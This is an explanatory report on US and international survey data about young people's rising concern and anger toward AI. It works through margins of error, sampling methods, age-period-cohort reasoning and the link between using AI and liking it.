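# Young People's Attitudes to AI: Why They Have Turned Hostile and Whether the Hostility Will Last

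## What surveys of opinion on AI can and cannot show

American pollsters began regularly surveying young people's attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s, as chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Adults under 30 adopted the tools quickly. In July 2025, at least half of them had used AI to search for information or to brainstorm, according to *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AI companies court this age group with free student subscriptions and paid campus ambassadors. Yet Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that AI makes 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 angry, up nine percentage points from a year earlier.

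Gallup's respondents belong to Gen Z, people born from 1997 to 2012, who are about 14 to 29 years old in 2026. Several other surveys reach only the adults among them, aged 18 to 29. The 1997 cutoff is a convention chosen by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Its president, Dimock (2019), called such cutoffs tools in *Defining generations* and warned that people within a generation can differ as much as the generations do. Nearly all the surveys cover only the United States, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

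Hostility means anger at AI, or the judgement that it does more harm than good. Concern is weaker, and people can feel it about things they approve of, as when a parent worries about a child's driving lessons but still pays for them. Pew has long asked people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. A rising share in the first group shows rising concern, but other questions are needed to establish whether those people are also hostile.

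Industry messaging is what AI companies and their leaders tell the public about AI in advertisements, offers, speeches and interviews. A free year of a chatbot for students counts, because the offer presents the product as a study aid. So does an interview in which a chief executive predicts that AI will eliminate office jobs. The term excludes news coverage, conversations with friends and a person's own experience with the tools. An ordinary opinion survey measures the combined effect of all these influences and cannot show which of them moved a given respondent.

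### Five different questions

Pollsters ask about at least five things that headlines tend to treat as one. One is emotion, which Gallup measures by asking people how far they agree with several endings to the sentence "Artificial intelligence makes me", including "curious", "anxious" and "angry". People respond to each ending separately, so a person can agree with all of them.

Surveys also measure whether people think AI does more harm than good. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, against 39% of those aged 30 to 49 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Fewer of the under-30s, 37%, expected a negative impact on themselves. Judgements also vary with what AI is used for. In June 2026, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than help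 people who use them for loneliness, while 23% thought the opposite (Pew Research Center, 2026). Adults under 50 were about evenly split on whether chatbots hurt or help people who use them for stress.

Forecasts about jobs are a third subject. Pew asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, and someone can answer "fewer" while feeling that their own job is safe. Trust in companies is a fourth subject. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of adults of all ages distrust companies on AI.

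Even answers about how often people use AI depend on how the question is worded. Pew asked adults under 30 about chatbots and found that 66% ever use them and 31% use them daily. Gallup asked people aged 14 to 29 about AI in their daily life and found that 22% use it daily. Pew also found that 34% of people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots daily, which contradicts the common picture of the young as far ahead of everyone else.

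Ruth, an invented respondent, is 22 and works in the accounts office of a trucking firm. She uses a chatbot every day to fix spreadsheet formulas and draft emails. She tells Gallup that AI makes her curious. She tells Pew that it will lead to fewer jobs, because she has watched it take ten minutes to match invoices that used to take her all afternoon. She expects its good and bad effects on society to be about equal, and she does not trust the companies that sell it. These answers are consistent, but a reporter could call her an enthusiast by citing her daily use and curiosity, or a pessimist by citing her job forecast and distrust. By the definition above, she is concerned but not hostile.

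In Gallup's survey, 69% of daily users said AI made them curious, but many young people who use AI also expect it to do harm. Pew found that 66% of under-30s use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults must belong to both groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports that 73% of under-30s expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, so at least 39% both use chatbots and expect fewer jobs.

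### How far chance can mislead

Any survey reaches only some of the people it describes, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence: if pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the formula is

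margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 55% of 569 adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 569), or about 4.1 percentage points either way, so the true share plausibly lies between about 51% and 59%.

Pew Research Center publishes a wider margin for this group, 4.7 points, because of weighting. Some kinds of people answer surveys less readily than others, so pollsters count each of their answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. This reduces bias but makes the result less precise, because it then depends more heavily on fewer people. Suppose that in a sample of ten, two people each count as three and the other eight each count as half a person, so the total is still ten. By a standard approximation (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of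 the squared weights), the sample is as precise as five equally weighted interviews.

Statisticians call the resulting increase in variability the design effect, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that a pollster who leaves it out overstates the survey's precision. In the June sample, it makes the 569 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 430. The effect is larger in Gallup's survey of 1,572 people, whose published margin of 3.6 points is what a simple random sample of about 740 would give. With Pew's wider margin, the 55% becomes a range from 50.3% to 59.7%, which only narrowly supports the statement that a majority of young adults are mainly concerned.

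A change between two surveys is less certain than either result alone, because both results carry error. For independent samples, the margin of error on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so if each survey has a margin of 4.7 points, the margin on the change is about 6.6. A rise of five points between the two surveys could easily be noise. A series of surveys whose results all move in the same direction is much better evidence of a real change than any one pair.

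The formula covers only chance error in sampling, so it leaves out other sources of error such as question wording. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its 2021 version of the concern question described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, while later versions dropped the description. Nobody knows how many points that change moved the results. Election polls give a rough idea of the total error because they can be checked against actual results. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* reports that the historical margin across 4,221 late-campaign polls was 6 to 7 points, while pollsters typically stated 3. The comparison is loose because election pollsters also have to predict who will vote, which AI pollsters do not. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends on a difference of two or three points.

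### Who answers

Pew and Gallup both draw their samples from probability-based panels, whose members are recruited at random, mostly by mail to home addresses, and answer mainly online. The method is sound in principle, but in practice most people approached never take part. For the June 2026 survey, 12% of those Pew had approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the members it contacted responded. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. Pew weights the answers by age, education, party and other characteristics, including how often people use the internet, which helps on a subject like AI. But weighting cannot correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents that nobody has measured.

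Opt-in samples consist of people who sign themselves up, often through online advertisements and for small rewards. They are cheap and common; YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* poll of August 2025 used one. Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, with 29,937 interviews in all, and found the opt-in samples about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*).

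This weakness is worst for young adults. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that included trap questions. In that survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Respondents who fell for the traps were especially likely to give their age as 18 to 29. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents claiming to be young, probably falsely in many cases, and cautions against concluding that young people are bad at surveys.

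Such people tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, which inflates rare opinions most. In a December 2023 opt-in poll for The Economist, one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged that finding almost certainly wrong, and UnHerd reported that Pew put the true figure nearer 3%. An opt-in poll that asked young people to agree or disagree that AI makes them angry would risk exaggerating their anger, and similar questions about hope and excitement would risk exaggerating those too.

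Most opinion trends come from repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Even if each sample is well recruited, this method tracks groups and cannot show which individuals have changed. If the angry share rises from 20% to 30%, then 10% of the group may have turned angry while nobody calmed down, or 25% may have turned angry while 15% calmed down. The second case would suggest a much less settled mood. To tell the two apart, researchers have to interview the same people again, which is called a panel study (a stricter sense of "panel" than a pool of willing respondents).

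The membership of an age group also changes over time. Adults aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were born from about 1992 to 2003, so the oldest were Millennials, the generation before Gen Z. By 2026 those Millennials had passed 30, and people from five later birth years had joined the group. A trend among "adults under 30" therefore reflects both changes in people's opinions and changes in who belongs to the group.

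### Age, period and cohort

Whether the hostility will last depends on whether it is an age, period or cohort effect. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life and fades as the person grows older. Pew Research Center observed in 2015 that Baby Boomers voted little in their youth but later became some of the most reliable voters. A period effect occurs when events change people of all ages at about the same time, as when the Watergate scandal lowered trust in government across the generations. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Americans who came of age in the Great Depression, for example, stayed strongly Democratic for decades.

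A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, because people of the same age were all born at about the same time. In a 2026 survey, the 20-year-olds were born around 2006 and the 40-year-olds around 1986. If the 20-year-olds are more hostile to AI, the cause could be that they are 20 or that they were born around 2006.

More years of data help less than one might expect. Suppose each birth year is one point more hostile than the year before it, and nobody ever changes their mind. Now suppose instead that people become one point less hostile with each year of age, while events make everybody one point more hostile each calendar year. The two accounts produce identical survey results in every age group and every year, because the effects of ageing and events cancel out within each person. But if the events stopped, each person's hostility would stay the same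 under the first account and fall by one point a year under the second.

Researchers deal with this problem by using extra assumptions and very long records. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends at least 50 years of data, and used nearly 60 years of census surveys to test two supposed traits of Millennials. It found that their low marriage rate was a generational difference, but that other factors explained their reluctance to move house. Pew's yearly question on AI goes back only to 2021, so its record is far shorter than the recommended 50 years.

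Opinion on marijuana shows the risk of guessing early whether a generation's views will last. In 1978, 47% of Baby Boomers wanted it legal; by 1990, as they approached middle age, 17% did. The anti-drug politics of the 1980s seems to explain the fall better than ageing does, because Generation X, whose oldest members were then only about 25, was almost as opposed, with 21% in favour. By 2015, support among Boomers was back up to 50%.

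In February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49. Today's 20-year-olds will be 40 in 2046. Starting from the 2026 figures, the table shows what to expect if one kind of effect acted alone.

| Kind of effect | Today's 20-year-olds at 40 | People who are 20 in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Down to about 39%, like people in mid-life now | About 48%, like the young now |
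| Period | Up or down with everyone else, depending on events | The same level as the 40-year-olds |
| Cohort | Still about 48% | Set by their own formative years |

A period effect that influenced all ages equally could explain a rise in every age group, but not the nine-point gap. The effects can also combine. Events sometimes influence people most in adolescence and early adulthood, while their views are still forming, and a reaction to the news can then last in that generation after it has faded in others.

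## Pew's yearly question: how adults under 30 came to worry as much as their elders

Between November 2021 and June 2026, Pew asked six samples of American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 37% to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since, standing at 52% in June 2026. In the breakdown by age that McClain and Park published in August 2026, concern has kept rising among adults under 30 while falling among people aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancel out in the national figure.

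Percentage of US adults more concerned than excited about AI, by age:

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern first jumped at every age between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, rising by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the December survey, so few respondents can have used it much. By the next summer, chatbots were constantly in the news and prominent AI researchers were publicly warning about the technology. Pew's question cannot separate these influences. But the jump was nearly the same size at every age, as one would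 expect from a period effect.

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 39% to 55%, a majority for the first time. The share rose by four points among people aged 30 to 49, fell by nine points among those aged 50 to 64, and was the same in 2026 as in 2024 among those 65 and over. The oldest group was still more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned, but the gap had shrunk from 20 points to four.

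Young adults also started out more enthusiastic. In 2021, 25% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of people 65 and over. By 2026, only 11% of young adults were mainly excited, about the same as among people aged 30 to 49. The share of young adults who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points from 2024, while the excited share and the share who felt both equally or gave no answer each fell by eight. The rise in concern therefore reflected lost enthusiasm as well as undecided people becoming worried.

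Pew Research Center changed the question's wording after 2021, but this probably had little effect on the results. The first figures from the new question were within two points of the old ones in every age group, though a real shift in opinion may have cancelled out the effect of the new wording. Anyone who distrusts the comparison can start from December 2022, since all the figures from then on come from the same question.

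### How solid is the rise from 47% to 55%?

The latest step is the one that made headlines, and it rests on fairly small samples. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, give a margin of error of 4.2 points for the 761 adults under 30 whom Pew interviewed in June 2025. Combined with the 4.7 points for June 2026, that gives a margin on the change of

√(4.2² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.3 points

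The eight-point rise exceeds this 6.3-point margin, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain all of it. That holds even if the rise before rounding was only a little over seven points. The size of the rise is much less certain than its existence, since anything from about 2 to about 14 points would fit the data.

The formula assumes independent samples, but Pew draws both years' samples from a standing panel, to which it has added new recruits about once a year since 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Some people probably answered in both years. Because a person's answers in one year tend to resemble those of the year before, the sampling errors partly cancel out, and the true margin on the change is somewhat smaller than 6.3.

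However, someone who checks all four age groups for a change has a nearly one in five chance of finding at least one that passes the 95% test by luck. Under a stricter test that allows for this, the rise among young adults is almost exactly at the threshold. A sceptic who looked only at the 2025 and 2026 surveys could reasonably remain unconvinced.

Over the longer record, the rise is too large to be explained by sampling error of the usual size. It was 16 points from 2024 to 2026, over two consecutive increases, and 26 points from December 2022 to 2026.

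The same arithmetic shows a less familiar change, a fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. Their concern fell by five points in the last year, which would be weak evidence by itself because the margin of error on the change is 4.7 points. But it was the third fall in a row, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. For the other two age groups, and for adults as a whole, the changes over the last year are small enough to be noise. In 2026, adults under 30 were clearly more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, and level, within the margins of error, with people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over.

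### New faces or changed minds?

People age into and out of the 18-to-29 bracket, so its average level of worry could have risen without anyone changing their mind, if the teenagers of 2021 were already worried enough when they reached adulthood.

The bracket covers twelve years of age. In five years, five of the twelve drop out at the top and five new ones come in at the bottom, so newcomers make up about 5/12 of the group and people who were in it all along make up 7/12. Suppose those who stayed were 31% concerned in 2021 and still 31% concerned in 2026. If x is the concerned share among the newcomers, then

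7/12 × 31% + 5/12 × x = 55%

which gives x ≈ 89%. Nearly nine in ten adults aged 18 to 22 would have to be more concerned than excited. No age group in Pew's table has ever gone above 61%. If the newcomers were as concerned as that record figure, the people who stayed must have gone from 31% to about 51% to bring the whole bracket to 55%.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The twelve years of age are about equally large, and deaths and migration make no real difference.
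- In 2021, the younger part of the bracket, which was going to stay in it, was as concerned as the whole. If it had been at 36% instead of 31%, the newcomers would need to be 82% concerned.
- The surveys are five years apart. They are actually about four years and seven months apart, which leaves room for fewer newcomers and raises the required figure to 93%.
- The survey results are exact. If the 2021 figure were really 4.7 points higher and the 2026 figure 4.7 points lower, the newcomers would still need to be 71% concerned.
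- The change of wording after 2021 had no effect.

Starting from December 2022, when 29% of young adults were concerned, removes the need for the last assumption. By June 2026, only three and a half years of newcomers had joined the group. For them alone to have raised the share to 55%, about 118% of them would have to be concerned, which is impossible. For the rise between 2025 and 2026, when only one year's worth of people turned 18, the figure is 143%.

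Many people who were already adults must therefore have changed their minds. This counts against the simplest version of a cohort effect, in which people born later are more hostile from the start and opinion changes only as they replace their elders. A more complicated version is still possible, in which people in their twenties become hostile together and then stay that way.

People aged 50 to 64 also changed their minds, but in the other direction. The share who were concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. About a fifth of the group was replaced in that time as people aged in and out of it, but this can't explain the whole drop. If those who stayed had remained at 59%, the group's figure would still have been slightly above 47%, even with no concerned newcomers. So several million Americans in late middle age apparently became less worried about AI while it was spreading fast,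 which shows that concern doesn't always grow.

Familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain this calming, because chatbot use also rose in age groups that became more concerned. Gottfried and colleagues found that use among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. It rose even more among people aged 30 to 49, from 41% to 61%, and their concern went up slightly. Among the under-30s, use rose from 55% to 66% while concern rose steeply.

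Pew's published group totals cannot show how many people changed their views in each direction, but a panel study by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March 2026, of whom 1,241 answered again in June and July. Both times, the centre asked whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Opinions on AI were therefore about as stable over the four months as people's reports of how often they used it, for which the correlation was 0.66. Some of the instability must come from careless answering, which affects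 any repeated question.

On average, opinions on this question did not become more negative between the two interviews, which were months apart. Among adults under 30, the negative share fell from 53% to 47%, but the second wave included only 213 young respondents, so a change of that size is well within sampling error. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area did grow, from 49% to 61% of all adults, and the centre found a similar shift when it compared each person's answers across the two interviews.

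### Level in worry, ahead in condemnation

The concern that Pew measures is a milder attitude than hostility. Gallup and Bentley University run the longest American survey series on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 30% of adults aged 18 to 29 chose "more harm" in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest of any age group, and young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell over the same year.

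Among all adults, the share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2023 and 2026 figures are almost the same, but young adults account for more of the 2026 figure. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, which implies that the share among people aged 30 and over was about 42% in 2023, about 30% in 2025 and about 37% in 2026. Young adults therefore went from being about 12 points less hostile than their elders in 2023 to about 10 points more hostile in 2026.

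This is a stronger reversal than in Pew's series, where the young have only caught up with older people. Different samples or dates could explain part of the difference, but other surveys from 2026 show a similar pattern. Young people are as worried as older people, but more negative when asked to judge AI's effects.

| Question and survey | Under 30 | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | 55% | 59% of those 65 and over |
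| Negative for society over 20 years (Pew, February 2026) | 48% | 35% of those 65 and over |
| Negative for them personally (Pew, February 2026) | 37% | 28% of those 65 and over |
| Negative for the US over 10 years (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 47% | 30% of those 65 and over |
| More harm than good (Bentley-Gallup, 2026) | 47% | about 37% of those 30 and over |

Gottfried and colleagues also found in the February survey that between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly, so the young do not stand out on that question either. Polls differ on how young people's job forecasts compare with those of older people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation. CBS News found in May that younger people were less likely than older people to foresee job cuts, and Pew found in June that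 under-30s were level with people aged 30 to 64.

Uncertainty among older people accounts for some of the gap between young and old in how they judge AI. In Pew's February survey, 21% of people 65 and over were not sure what AI would do to society, against 8% of the under-30s. Only 20% of the older group had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of the younger. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the young and 44% of the oldest expect a negative impact on society, which reduces the gap from 13 points to 8. Older Americans are often worried about AI without having made up their minds about it, while young adults more often have a definite, unfavourable opinion.

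A poll that pushed people to choose between good and bad found the same age pattern, but with higher percentages. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October survey with The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos in which 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among under-30s, 65% said bad, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and over. The 65% isn't directly comparable with Pew's 48% in February, because Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, and between a quarter and a half of each age group chose one of them. It is better to compare the differences between age groups, which are about the same size in the two polls.

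These surveys mostly show attitudes changing gradually with age. In the ABC poll, people in their thirties fall halfway between the young and everybody else. In the Annenberg survey from the summer, the negative shares were 47, 42, 40 and 30% from the youngest age group to the oldest, and the samples are too small to establish a difference between the first two groups. Only Pew's February survey shows a marked change at 30. Whatever has turned Gen Z against AI seems to have affected many Millennials too, which is a problem for explanations that rely on something only Gen Z went through, such as having a chatbot at school.

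The Annenberg centre also asked about AI's likely impact in particular areas, and young and old differed more over the environment than over jobs. In the summer, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. For employment, the figures were 69% and 50%. Many of the oldest were unsure about the environment, but the gap is still larger there than on employment (25 points against 16) when unsure respondents are excluded. In the spring survey, 53% of the young and 25% of the oldest expected a bad effect on household utility costs. The two groups nearly agreed on privacy, with 72% of the young and 64% of the oldest expecting harm.

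Each of these subgroups contains only two or three hundred people, so the exact ranking of the gaps deserves little weight. Still, young people differ from their elders on electricity, the environment, education and the accuracy of news as well as on work. Economic insecurity may be a large part of their hostility, but they have other concerns about AI too.

### Young people in other countries

In the first half of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement over AI. In about three-quarters of the countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned. In the rest, including India, Nigeria and South Korea, the survey found no clear difference between the age groups, and concern among adults as a whole was fairly low, at 16 to 32%.

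The table gives a selection from the figures that Poushter and colleagues published, in order of concern among the young.

| Country | Concerned, 18–34 | Concerned, 50 and over | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 54% | 7 |
| Australia | 42% | 57% | 15 |
| Canada | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| Italy | 34% | 58% | 24 |
| Brazil | 32% | 60% | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 46% | 15 |
| France | 25% | 42% | 17 |
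| Spain | 24% | 45% | 21 |
| Germany | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Greece | 18% | 59% | 41 |
| Japan | 14% | 38% | 24 |

Concern was unusually high among young Americans, but not among older ones. Of the countries where Pew reported a figure for young adults, the United States had the highest, and the smallest gap between young and old. Older Americans, at 54%, were less concerned than people over 50 in Australia, Italy, Greece and Brazil. In Greece, though, fewer than one in five young adults were mainly concerned. These figures predate the American rise to 55%.

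The survey method may account for some of the American lead. Pew surveyed most of its American respondents online and used a mostly online panel in Australia, but in the other countries its interviewers telephoned people or visited them at home. People often give more positive answers to a live interviewer than they do online, and the United States and Australia are the two countries with the most worried young people. No one can say how much of the 11-point difference between the United States and Canada this explains. It seems very unlikely to explain the 27-point difference from Germany, especially since older Germans spoke to the same interviewers and expressed more concern than younger ones.

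The AI Monitor, a yearly Ipsos survey, has more recent international figures for the public as a whole. It asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make people excited. In the 2026 edition, 62% of people in Britain were nervous, compared with a 32-country average of 50%, and 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found people in Europe and North America more nervous on average than those elsewhere. These results cannot be compared with Pew's, because Ipsos lets people say they are both nervous and excited, while Pew asks which feeling is stronger.

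The British result covers all ages, so it does not show that young Britons have turned against AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern was 15 points lower among young Britons than among those over 50. An anxious public with less anxious young people was the usual pattern in Europe that year. Gen Z workers in the Ipsos survey were, if anything, more appreciative of AI than average, with 68% saying it had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 62% of workers of all ages. This does not show that they like AI, since some Americans use chatbots daily and still expect them to do harm.

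As of 2025, strong concern among the young was mainly an American phenomenon, shared to a lesser degree by Australia and Canada. Young people in Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel were far less concerned, so it was not a general feature of rich countries. The share of young people who were mainly concerned was smaller in those four countries than in Brazil. These figures measure only concern, and Pew did not ask the international samples whether AI does more harm than good, so it is largely unknown how hostile young people outside the United States are.

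Several popular explanations fit these differences between countries poorly. Chatbots are much the same in Germany as in the United States, so the product alone cannot account for a difference of 27 points. Ignorance is no better an explanation. More young Germans than young Americans had heard a lot about AI (72% against 60%), and in many countries the people who had heard the most were the most likely to be excited.

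General economic hardship also fails to explain why young people worry more in some countries than in others. Greece and Spain have long had some of the highest youth unemployment in the European Union, yet their young people worried about AI only about half as much as young Americans did, or less. The economic explanation could still hold if the worry comes from a specific fear of losing office work to AI, which may be strongest where many graduates compete for such jobs and employers adopt AI early. That is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than saying that poverty makes young people angry, and it needs evidence about jobs.

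Distrust of government explains young people's worry no better. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the lowest share in the survey, compared with about two-thirds or more of Australians. Yet young Greeks were less than half as worried as young Australians.

The American lead has two possible explanations. One is that American conditions are special. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, their executives' predictions about jobs dominate the news, and young Americans may be reacting to both. The other is that young Americans became worried earlier, and young people in Britain, Canada and Germany will follow as AI reaches their own workplaces. In December 2022 only 29% of American adults under 30 were mainly concerned, about the same as the 31% of young Britons in 2025, and within three and a half years the American figure had almost doubled.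 Repeating the 25-country survey would do much to show which explanation is right, because if young people elsewhere stay calm while they use the same products and face the same automation, the cause must be particular to the United States.

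## Gallup's survey of ages 14 to 29: steady use and rising anger

Gallup's survey of Gen Z includes people under 18 and measures anger, while Pew's yearly question does neither. Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, 2026. Of these, 877 were adult members of its panel, and Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through a parent on the panel. A year earlier, it had asked 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 most of the same questions for *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*.

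The age limits moved up by a year between the surveys, so both cover the same birth years. Because no one ages into or out of that group, newcomers cannot explain a change in its opinions, as they might in Pew's bracket of adults under 30. Ageing alone is also an unlikely explanation. If each year of age added nine points to the share who are angry, that share would be 135 points higher among 29-year-olds than among 14-year-olds, which is impossible. Something in the year between the surveys must have changed young people's feelings.

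The Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures paid for the surveys. The foundation, the charity of the family that founded Walmart, makes grants to improve schools, and GSV Ventures invests in education technology companies. Neither has an obvious reason to want bad news about AI, so the negative findings are easier to believe. Their interests more plausibly affect the advice and the choice of questions, most of which concern school, learning and work. Gallup recommends "structured, purposeful AI engagement" in schools and workplaces, which education technology companies could sell. *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), a report on the survey by the news site The 74, discloses that the foundation also helps fund the site.

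### What changed in a year

Percentage of Gen Z who agree that AI gives them each feeling, and who use it:

| | March 2025 | February–March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36 | 22 | −14 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | −9 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | +9 |
| Anxious | 41 | 42 | +1 |
| Curious | no figure | 49 | |
| Use AI at least weekly | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| Never use AI | 21 | 19 | −2 |

The margin of error was 2.4 points in the first survey and 3.6 in the second, so only a change of more than about 4.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The falls in excitement and hope and the rise in anger are all well above that threshold. The rise in weekly use is below it, and Gallup treats use as level. In a separate series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good rose 11 points over the same year, which supports the trend toward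 more negative views. The next survey in the Gen Z series, which Gallup (2026) released in August, dealt with school life and gave no new figures on feelings about AI, so there is no third reading yet.

Anger is still a minority feeling, and curiosity is the most common of the five emotions. In an interview with Walsh (2026) for *Frustration, Skepticism*, Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of Gallup's report, called anger and anxiety the most prevalent emotions, which is true only if curiosity is left out.

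Most of the young people who were angry about AI in 2025 were also anxious about it. That year, 41% of Gen Z said AI made them anxious, 22% said it made them angry, and 47% felt at least one of the two. About 16% therefore felt both, which is roughly three in four of those who were angry. Another 25% were anxious but not angry. Gallup's 2026 report does not repeat this breakdown, but anger rose while anxiety stayed level, so a reasonable guess is that some of those anxious people have since become angry too.

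### Do people who use AI come to like it?

Feelings about AI differ enormously between the 22% of Gen Z who use it every day and the 19% who never do. The 2026 figures are:

| AI makes them | Daily users | Never use it |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Nearly two-thirds of young people who are angry about AI use it at least occasionally. Non-users are more than three times as likely as daily users to be angry, but they are a small group. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of anger shows that, of the 31% of Gen Z who are angry, non-users account for about 11 percentage points, daily users for about 4, and people who use AI weekly, monthly or a few times a year for the remaining 16.

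The table may show that using AI makes people like it more, because those who try a chatbot find it helpful and become less afraid. It may instead show that people who already dislike AI avoid it. Schools and companies could reduce hostility by getting more young people to use AI if the first explanation is right. Under the second, the people they persuaded would use AI and still dislike it.

Other surveys find the same link between using AI and liking it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyses answers that American adults gave in August 2024. Users of generative AI had about 42% lower odds of giving a more negative forecast of its impact than non-users of the same age, sex, race, education, income, region and politics. Differences in income or politics, for example, therefore do not fully explain the link. But as the paper points out, a survey taken at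 one time cannot show whether using AI leads people to like it or liking it leads them to use it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found the same pattern among computing students, with the same limitation. Most research on students and AI consists of one-time surveys, according to *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which instead followed opinion at Ulster University in Northern Ireland over three survey waves.

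Some people do avoid AI on principle. PYMNTS's *Nearly 70% of Millennials Say Gen AI Helps Them Work Smarter* reports a June 2025 survey in which 40% of Gen Z non-users said they stayed away because of AI's broader impact. More than four in ten Baby Boomer non-users gave lack of exposure as their main reason, according to PYMNTS's *57% of US Adults Use Gen AI as Millennials Pull Ahead*. An introduction to the tools might win over many of those older non-users, but it seems less likely to persuade a 20-year-old who already knows what a chatbot does and objects to it.

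But most students who dislike AI still use it. At one American liberal arts college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) scored how positive or negative students' written comments about AI were. Between 69% and 85% of those with negative scores had used AI for academic work that semester, compared with 87% to 100% of those with positive scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the link between students' opinions of AI's effect on learning and how often they used it was even weaker, and could easily be due to chance. Many people use AI without liking it when classmates and coursework push them towards it.

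Young people's surroundings may also influence both how much they use AI and how much they like it. Gallup found that school students whose parents often use AI use it much more themselves. A teenager whose mother uses AI and is enthusiastic about it may pick up both the habit and the enthusiasm from her, in which case neither caused the other.

### Why another year of practice did not help

Over a year, excitement about AI among daily users fell by 18 points, from 62% to 44%, and hope fell by 11 points. Young people used AI as much as before during that year and gained easier access to it at school. If using AI makes people like it, their attitudes should have at least held steady. The decline is stronger evidence against that idea than a single year's results.

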